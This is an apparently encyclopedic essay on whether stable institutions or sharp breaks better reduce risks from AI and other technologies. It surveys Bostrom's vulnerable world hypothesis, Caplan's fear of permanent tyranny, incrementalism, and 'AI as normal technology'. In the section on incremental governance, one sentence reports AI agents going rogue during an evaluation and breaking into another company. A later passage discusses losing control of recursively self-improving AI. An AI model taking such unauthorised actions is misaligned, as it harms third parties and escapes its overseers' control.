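# Does stability or disruption better protect against technological risk?

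## What stability and disruption mean in this debate

Technological risk is the chance of large-scale harm from inventions such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who take this risk seriously disagree about what kind of change would reduce it. Some think dangerous technologies will become safe only after a sharp break with the institutions, industries or research programmes behind them. Others see such breaks as the greater danger and trust steady institutions and step-by-step rules to reduce the risk more effectively. The dispute applies to any powerful invention, though in 2026 the most vocal debate is about AI.

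The question is hard partly because a single act can disrupt one thing and stabilise another. A halt to AI development would disrupt the companies that build AI as abruptly as almost any government action could, yet many people support a halt so that the rest of society can stay roughly as it is. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, a September 2026 essay in The American Conservative, appeals to readers who want to conserve their values, institutions and way of life, and who distrust swift change from any source. Those readers see AI as the disruption and restraint as a way to conserve what they have. An investor who sees technical progress as the normal course of things will call the same restraint a disruption. Both use the word correctly because they are applying it to different structures.

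Stability means that a structure continues, though it may change slowly. Disruption is an abrupt, large change to a structure. This debate concerns three structures: the course of technology (what people invent, in which order and how fast); the firms and markets that drive it; and the political order around them (the states, laws and distribution of power under which people live).

A shock to one of these does not necessarily affect the others. In 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain threat" after it refused a contract that lacked a promise not to use its technology for autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance. The label would have forced firms such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut business ties with Anthropic, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). That would have severely disrupted one firm but hardly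 slowed military AI, because the department still wanted the technology, with fewer conditions on its use.

### Why a stable outcome can still be a catastrophe

The worst technological risk is existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. Extinction alone is too crude a test because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only from the heat death of the universe. The loss lies in dying out early. A catastrophe in this sense may also leave everyone alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and gives the example of a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

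The loss can also be gradual. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom used the term "whimpers" for futures in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably away from everything people now value. A slow, smooth change can therefore end as badly as a violent one.

Bostrom illustrates the point with a rocket, which is fairly stable on the launch pad and in space but not in mid-air. A pilot who throttles back until the rocket hovers makes its position steadier for a while, but it crashes when the fuel runs out. It would have been better to burn fuel faster and escape gravity. On this account, the goal is a sustainable trajectory, which may pass through less stable states. The analogy assumes that humanity has already left the pad and cannot land again, which is roughly what advocates of a halt deny. Bostrom also concedes that the rocket's fuel problem has a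 known solution, while humanity's problem does not.

### Four positions on a grid

If we set aside firms and markets for now, the debate is about whether a dangerous technology continues or stops, and whether the political order stays or is replaced. These two choices combine to give four positions.

| | The political order stays | The political order changes fundamentally |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology continues** | State laws that oblige AI companies to report safety incidents | Global coordination and surveillance strong enough to contain dangerous inventions |
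| **The technology stops** | A federal ban on superintelligence | A revolution against industrial society |

The upper left cell holds incremental governance, which means managing a risk through small, correctable rules made by existing institutions. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that requires AI firms to report safety incidents within 15 days or face penalties of up to $1m, and New York followed three months later with faster disclosure and larger fines. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* also describes a gap in the Californian law. When OpenAI's AI agents went rogue and broke into another company, Hugging Face, the law did not apply because the incident happened during an evaluation. A legislature can close such a gap with an amendment, which is the main attraction of incremental governance, but the approach depends on people surviving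 the first failure.

The cell below it contains the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all tasks. The ban would work through an ordinary statute and a new federal department, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The upper right cell contains proposals such as Bostrom's for worldwide coordination, under which invention could continue.

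Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people in the United States, is a notorious example of the position in the lower right cell. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a philosophical study of his views, recounts that in 1995 he sent his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, to two newspapers and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. In it he argued that the larger the industrial system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so if it is to break down, it should do so soon. Because this argument is conditional, it gives no reason to bring about a breakdown that might never come. Kaczynski also wrote that his revolution would overthrow the economic and technological basis of society, not its governments. He still fits the cell because it is hard to see how a modern state could keep its present form without industry.

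Positions can move from one cell to another once someone has to enforce them. Bostrom observes that giving up a dangerous line of research may work only if every state takes part, because a single defector could cancel the benefit. He adds that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group within its borders. Enforcing a ban that began as an ordinary law could therefore change the political order considerably.

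### Karnofsky's ship

A finer classification comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, an essay of 2021 on his blog Cold Takes, he compares the world to a ship and distinguishes five ways of trying to help the people on board:

- Rowing moves the ship faster towards wherever it is going. In the world this means advancing science, technology and economic growth.
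- Steering means looking ahead to particular future events, such as climate change or the arrival of transformative AI, and acting to reach a better destination.
- Anchoring holds the ship in place, or tries to restore the world of a generation or two ago.
- Equity seeks fairer relations among the passengers, for instance through redistribution.
- Mutiny challenges the ship's premise and power structure, as those do who would abolish private property.

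Anchoring is the clearest case of stability, since it would preserve all three structures. Mutiny is the clearest case of disruption, though it would disrupt only the political and economic order; mutineers may want more technology or less. Equity mostly works through slow change within the existing order, so it falls on the side of stability, at least until redistribution is large and quick enough to alter who holds power. Rowing is hard to classify because it leaves the political order alone and keeps technology on its present course, yet the growth it promotes has changed ordinary life over the past two centuries more than most revolutions have. Steering has no fixed place because it covers very different policies. One kind, which Karnofsky calls differential technological development, speeds up protective inventions and delays dangerous ones, but steering could equally mean an outright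 halt or a new world institution.

Karnofsky bases his verdicts on his reading of history. He thinks rowing has made life better for the vast majority of people over the last couple of hundred years, though he admits he cannot fully say why, and he would be cautious about a dramatic acceleration. He thinks steering has an unimpressive record, with historical Communism as the bad example, but he supports it now because he believes the decisive events of this century are easier to foresee than earlier ones were. He accepts one version of anchoring, the demand that changes be gradual so that people can correct course as they go, and adds that most change in rich countries already happens that way. He is sceptical of mutiny and unsure what its advocates mean, because some want a revolution, some want much more redistribution, and some seem to be expressing an attitude without a programme.

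Commenters challenged *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Larks argued that if there are icebergs ahead, the case for steering is also a case for slowing down, much as a driver brakes before knowing exactly what the danger is. Samuel Knoche asked what follows if the people at the helm are the ones heading blindly for the icebergs, in which case mutiny might be worth considering, or if the ship is taking on water and the lower decks are drowning, in which case more speed might be. This is a fair objection to relying on the metaphor, and Karnofsky would probably accept it, since he writes that any of the five actions in the title could matter most depending on the details of the voyage.

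### Political labels

Libertarians hold that individual liberty and decentralised choice should prevail, and they distrust concentrated state power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range from those who would leave even protection to private markets to classical liberals who accept public goods and limited welfare payments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, left-libertarians share the usual libertarian view of rights over one's own person but put egalitarian limits on the ownership of natural resources. Progressives hold that public power should correct inequality and private harm, and they distrust concentrated corporate power. That distrust is central to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which reports the argument that the heads of a few large technology companies should not write their own rules.

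Political creed doesn't determine whether someone favors stability or disruption. Among libertarians, Reason opposes both a temporary halt on AI and government control of it, yet wants technology that forces restraint on the state, which would shift power between citizens and governments. Those who would abolish the state altogether favor disruption by any standard. Dean Ball has both impulses. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he describes himself as mostly libertarian in policy and conservative by affection, opposes pauses on AI, and is wary of top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones. Yet he would also delete entire domains of existing law, which he compares to a controlled burn in a forest.

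Progressives are also divided. Sanders and Casar would stop a technology but keep the constitutional order, while Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on societal collapse, focuses on the order itself. In Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he blames collapse on growing concentrations of power and wealth, and suggests a cap on personal wealth and a public ledger of all transactions. At an event described by Stanford University (2026), he also argued that democracy makes societies more durable. His remedy would disrupt the distribution of property to help society last.

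Alliances over AI are similarly mixed. Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon both spoke at a gathering in Washington on September 15th, 2026 to demand a slowdown. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* found that the divisions "do not follow familiar lines". Views still partly differ by party. Hindustan Times reported that Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action that month, while the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought the laboratories should police themselves.

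### What kind of evidence there is

The evidence in this debate includes arguments from political principle, mathematical models, experiments, studies of past restraint and upheaval, and surveys of experts and the public. All of it is limited by the fact that nobody has ever observed the worst outcome. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* concludes that data on past events therefore cannot measure the risk. The historical record also could not include an event that wiped out all life, since no one would be left to study it. Several authors think this makes the past appear safer than it was, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that it biases the estimates.

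Models can extend limited data, but their results depend heavily on their inputs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method. In one of their examples, two groups of researchers estimated the risk from laboratory work that makes influenza more dangerous. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Expert estimates also vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

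The economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues compared the parts of Europe that revolutionary France occupied and radically reformed with parts it did not. The reformed areas urbanised and grew faster, especially after 1850. When a commenter cited the study in the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, David Manheim replied that the French had exported laws they had already tried for a decade, which is weak support for wholly new systems. The study also measured prosperity, and richer societies do not necessarily handle dangerous inventions better.

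Waiting for stronger evidence carries its own risks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe an "evidence dilemma" in which, by the time anyone is certain that AI is about to advance explosively, it will be too late to prepare. Bostrom argued more generally in 2002 that trial and error fails where the first error is final. These arguments weaken the case for relying on small corrections alone, but they do not justify a sharp break, because a failed attempt to rebuild a political order might be just as hard to undo. Bostrom also warned in 2013 that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security bureaucracies, and that clumsy precautions of this kind could easily increase existential risk.

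## The argument for rebuilding the political order

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for changing the political order so that people can safely keep inventing. It compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

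Bostrom illustrates the role of luck by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. In his alternative, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method for themselves. Hundreds of people might then each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under strict surveillance.

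### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, but the threshold is still well below extinction. He sets it there because he thinks people who distrust surveillance would still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

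The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
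- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Under these conditions a black ball could do its damage in four ways.

| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | People who mean well and coordinate well set off a hidden danger by accident | A physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into "strange matter" |
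| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | Whichever nuclear power strikes first can wipe out the other's arsenal |
| Type 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | The climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C |

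Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

The wording of the hypothesis suggests four possible responses. People could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom sees limited promise in the first two.

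A general halt to technology would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. He does favour differential technological development, which Karnofsky counts as a kind of steering. For instance, he would delay laser enrichment of uranium because it would make bombs easier to build, while it might make nuclear energy only slightly cheaper. Such delays do not help when protection remains much harder than destruction, which may be permanently true of some dangers.

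Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the type 1 danger. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, because one person might be able to kill a million people, a billion, or everyone. He treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. If the number needed could fall anywhere across five powers of ten, the chance of that is about 6%.

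The remaining options are policing and governance. To illustrate intensive policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a name he chose for its Orwellian sound, around the neck. The tag carries cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that if the tag system cost about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1% of its output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. Nobody has costed a real design, so the $140 only illustrates what falling prices for cameras and computing might allow. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

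Surveillance does not restrain the states that run it, so type 2a dangers call for global governance. An effective global institution could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then inspect for cheating, or it could keep an arsenal of its own. It could also compel a state to monitor its citizens if that state had refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy. Bostrom writes that, for the narrow purpose of stabilising the world, one superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, without a world parliament. He doubts that states would voluntarily cooperate in time. Most Manhattan Project scientists favoured international control of atomic energy, as in the Baruch Plan, but governments later spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament.

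He also argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear. A surveillance network would take years to build and a treaty might take decades, whereas a blogger could explain tomorrow how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. One compromise would be to build the system early and keep it on standby. He wants a fundamental change in the political order, but not necessarily a disruptive one. He describes one path on which convenient gadgets lead society to near-total transparency by small steps, and an abrupt one on which governments rush to build the system after losing a few cities. He favors acting early partly because a project begun in calm conditions would probably go better than one begun in a panic.

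His endorsement is weaker than the Panopticon might suggest. He says that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to give an overall verdict. He suggests starting with modest steps, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored firms may synthesise DNA, but warns that these cover only some scenarios and that fundamental change may be the only general protection.

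### Huemer's problem for libertarians

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, reached a similar conclusion reluctantly. In a blog post, *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Huemer presents what he considers an important and hard-to-answer argument against liberty. It has three premises:

- The survival of humanity matters enormously. If eight billion people live at any one time for another million years, and each lives for 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore costs 100 million lives in expectation.
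- Technologies become more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn almost all of them to bad ends. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.
- People are diverse. Among eight billion, at least one will think that destroying everything is a good idea.

A society that leaves individuals free and unwatched will therefore not survive once technology reaches that point. Huemer says his title exaggerates, because the argument supports "a pretty intrusive state" and gives no reason to ban private property or criticism of the government.

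Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, which has worked so far because there are few of them, but nobody can foresee every future threat. People could build defences, but attack is usually cheaper. During the Cold War the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviets that America would answer a Soviet missile defence system by building more missiles, and the Soviets gave up the idea. The third remedy is to monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials. Huemer has no better alternative of his own, and he leaves a fourth heading blank for readers to fill in.

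One reader proposed monitoring dangerous machines instead of people, but Huemer thought people would disable the software. Another, Yujiri, objected that states are more dangerous than individuals. Huemer replied that large groups almost never want to die. He expected humanity to be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it, but to last far longer if only the largest governments could. Yujiri also argued that tyranny would lower the quality of every future life. This is true, but if the premises hold, the argument still favors tyranny. If tyranny halved the value of 100 trillion lives, it would still preserve the equivalent of 50 trillion that would otherwise never exist.

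The second premise looks the weakest. It extends a real trend to its extreme and assumes that defences will not keep up. A commenter called Brian pointed out that the same trend should first let people cause smaller disasters, such as taking down the internet, which would give everyone else a warning. Bostrom's version of the argument is less vulnerable to this objection. It requires only a fair chance that some dangerous capability will arrive, and he allows that the warning could be very short.

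### Caplan's fear of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges a serious danger in his remedy. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had explained how such a regime could last.

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable. Military defeat ended Nazi rule, but Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems softened only under successors such as Khrushchev and Deng, who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks this happened mainly because the party elite could see how much richer and happier people were in freer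 countries. A regime can hide the comparison by closing its borders, but it then stagnates and its rivals overtake it. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma because it would have no freer neighbours and no rivals.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these figures are guesses, and they rest on little historical evidence, since he counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Still, the 250-fold difference between the last two estimates shows how much he thinks depends on having countries outside the regime.

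In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present order does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically. He worries that it might decay later, when no free country would remain to act as a safety valve.

Caplan's argument counts much more against global governance than against surveillance. He thinks better surveillance alone would hardly prolong a tyranny, because regimes without it already kept their people in fear, and the real threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics. If separate countries each monitored their own citizens, the safety valve would remain. Bostrom could add that he asks only for the power to settle disputes in which failure would mean devastation,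 and that this power need not extend to anything else. Caplan doubts it would stay so narrow. He expects that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

It is unclear how likely the worst case is. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. This would be difficult, but a world government created for safety would already have completed the first step. Caplan concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he objects to people who are too quick to believe in the doom, because he thinks few problems in history turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the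 time.

Bostrom has two further answers. The first is to design surveillance so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and so that each official sees only the information the task requires. He admits that this needs further study to see if it would work in practice. The second is that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting for general protection against type 1 dangers, depending on how large the two risks are.

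### Tabarrok's case for liberty and faster progress

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok questions whether the remedy would reduce the danger at all. He argues that most black balls have antidotes somewhere in the urn. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without anyone monitoring laboratories. If most black balls do have antidotes, drawing many balls at once is safer, because a danger and its antidote are more likely to come out together.

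Suppose, for example, that an urn of ten balls holds one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw five at a time, the chance that the antidote comes out before the black ball or in the same handful rises to 13 in 18, or about 72%. Tabarrok adds that faster progress also shortens the period between a danger and its antidote when the danger comes first. That reduces the risk if the danger accumulates with each year of exposure, but not if a black ball does its damage as soon as someone draws it.

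A commenter on the essay objected that discovering something is different from deploying it, since a terrorist needs to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. Tabarrok replied that by an antidote he means a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball even when both arrive together. The argument then works, but only because the definition assumes the point in dispute, that such antidotes exist for the worst inventions. Another commenter, Zach, likewise argued from Bostrom's side that if protective equipment would save civilisation from a virus, the virus was never a type 1 black ball. These definitions settle very little, because nobody knows which kind of invention is still in the urn.

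Tabarrok also argues that a world state might not choose to suppress a black ball, even if, as Bostrom shows, one with enough power could. Most governments still subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, though they have the power to stop, because small organised groups benefit. The rulers of a surveillance state would also have reasons to hold back inventions that might help rivals, to crush dissent, and to develop nuclear weapons and powerful AI to stay in control. States carried out the human acts that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. Tabarrok cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the people then alive.

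Caplan gives a further reason for doubt, which is that officials under a totalitarian regime are afraid to report bad news, and so Stalin could ignore overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan also notes that such regimes can act very effectively on dangers they take seriously.

How much this matters depends on the type of danger. Rulers do not want to die in a plague, so they have good reason to stop a lone fanatic from making one. Huemer's reply to his critics seems right in this case. Rulers have much less reason to stop a slow harm that enriches their supporters, or a risky weapon that strengthens their own position. Bostrom partly concedes this in a note, writing that surveillance might make world leaders either more or less prone to foolish decisions. The case for preventive policing is therefore strongest against type 1 dangers and fairly weak against accidents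 rulers might cause themselves.

### A yearly risk against a one-off risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe under the present order is 0.1% a year. Suppose also that stronger policing and global governance would cut this to 0.01%, but that setting them up would carry a one-off 10% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the options can be compared by the chance of avoiding both for T years, which is 0.999^T without the reform and 0.9 × 0.9999^T with it.

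| Period | Chance of disaster under the present order | Chance of disaster with the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| 200 years | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| 500 years | 39.4% | 14.4% |

The reform becomes the safer choice after about 117 years. If the chance of lock-in is 25%, the figure Caplan gives for a single world state, this takes about 320 years. If the chance is 10% but the reform only halves the yearly risk, it takes about 210. The reform still becomes safer eventually in both cases, because a yearly risk that never stops accumulates until it exceeds any one-off risk short of certainty.

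The result depends mainly on how long each danger lasts. If protective inventions would end the yearly risk within 50 years, as Tabarrok's argument suggests they might, the reform roughly doubles the chance of disaster. If the danger is permanent, as Huemer fears, the reform eventually makes disaster much less likely. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe is as final as the tyranny. Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe is only 15% deaths, and if the world could recover from such a loss, it should not be counted as equal to a permanent tyranny.

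The other half of the assumption is that the risk of tyranny comes only once. Caplan worries that a democratic world government could decay at any time. If we replace the one-off 10% with a 0.1% chance each year that the new order turns into a permanent tyranny, its total yearly risk is about 0.11%, which makes it worse than the present order over every period. One of Tabarrok's critics suggested using strong surveillance only while the danger is unusually high. That would limit exposure to the risk of tyranny, if those who hold the powers give them up afterwards.

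## The argument for gradual change through existing institutions

Caplan's main objection to a world government is that nobody could correct it once it went bad. The classic case for gradual change extends this concern to every reform, arguing that people should move in steps small enough to reveal a mistake while they can still undo it. The philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom developed the best-known versions of this argument in the mid-twentieth century. They were thinking of totalitarian planning and everyday administration, not dangerous inventions, so it is unclear how well their reasoning applies to technological risk.

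### Popper and Lindblom on small steps

Popper wrote his two books on the subject while teaching in New Zealand and called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts two kinds of reformer. The utopian engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal state and treats practical politics as the means of building it. The piecemeal engineer may also have a blueprint in mind, but works on particular evils one at a time. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* summarises the method from Popper's other book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, as making a small adjustment and using what is learned from the result to make the next one.

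Popper thought utopian engineers could not learn in this way. When rulers remake a whole society at once, so many things change that nobody can tell which change caused which effect. *The Politics of Democracy* quotes Popper's claim that a plan on that scale also demands "a strong centralized rule of a few". Those few have to silence dissent to carry out the plan, so they don't hear the complaints that would have shown them it was failing.

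Popper allowed that piecemeal reform could be wide in scope and might even rewrite a constitution, so "small" is a slightly misleading word for what he wanted. He required reformers to compare the results they expected with the results they got, and to avoid changes too complicated for that comparison. By this standard, a temporary ban on one kind of research could count as piecemeal, because legislators can watch its effects and repeal it. A company that puts a poorly understood system into millions of workplaces within a few months might fail the standard, even though no law has changed.

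Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under what he calls the root method, the official ranks every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then works out which of all possible policies would achieve the most. These range from abolishing all prices and markets to removing all public controls. No official has the time or knowledge to do all this. Under the branch method, the official aims to keep prices level, bears one or two other goals in mind, and compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. The choice will probably be partly wrong, so the official expects to revisit it.

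Lindblom thought small steps protected against lasting mistakes. Earlier steps show what a similar step is likely to do, each new step tests the last prediction, and an official can quickly reverse a small step. The obvious weakness is that an official who works this way ignores most of a policy's consequences. Lindblom answered, as *Assessing incrementalism* recounts, that every important interest has a watchdog, so a group that suffers from a policy will protest and the next round of policy will take the protest into account.

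Gradual change works only if a mistake does limited harm and people notice the harm, trace it to its cause, and can still put it right.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily steer a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers have built habits and investments around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives this dilemma as one reason why governments fall behind new technologies.

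The dilemma is a problem for both sides. Acting early is easier, but those who want an early halt must decide when they know least, and may stop something harmless or target the wrong danger. Waiting for evidence allows better-informed corrections, though those who wait may no longer have the power to make them.

Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives open, even when this requires some sacrifice. This is still gradualism, but it asks people to make that sacrifice before they know whether they will need to change course. It counts against letting an economy depend on a single AI supplier, and equally against creating a world authority that nobody could dissolve.

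### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the leading modern case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the slow spread of those products through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have time to respond even if the methods improve very fast.

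Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and training around it. In medicine, caution slows adoption further. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed in the test data that the doctor already suspected sepsis. They also cite the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Markets survived, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which is how Popper intended his method to work.

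For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, an idea with a longer history in the work of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It means preparing before harm occurs, so that shocks do less damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit the number of people who have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They have several reasons for preferring resilience:

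- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more draconian.
- If most applications rely on a few permitted models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
- A single leak or technical breakthrough could defeat the whole policy, and people who had relied on it would have few other defences.
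- Many defences work whatever the source of the threat. Screening orders for synthetic DNA hinders a bioterrorist who used a chatbot and one who used a textbook.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI may be wrong, and they want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if it is. Their examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They admit that some of their other proposals don't meet this standard. Open models and competition among regulators would spread power more widely, but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. This looks like the weakest part of their programme, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, which makes open release one of the least reversible steps in AI policy.

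### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extended the idea of resilience to cover diffuse harms, which could include the unexpected effects of AI companions on their users. They also argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not overcome them just by improving its own design.

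In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal and concluded that its risks are not. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

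Kapoor and Narayanan make two large concessions in the same essay. Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Resilience also depends on legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government does badly. They reply that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be right, but their plan then depends on a reform that has not happened.

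The most important qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that people could lose control if the loop were fully closed, with no human bottleneck, and that this would be a better target for regulation than computing power. The 2025 essay had treated the speed of progress in AI methods as largely irrelevant.

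### Errors that nobody survives

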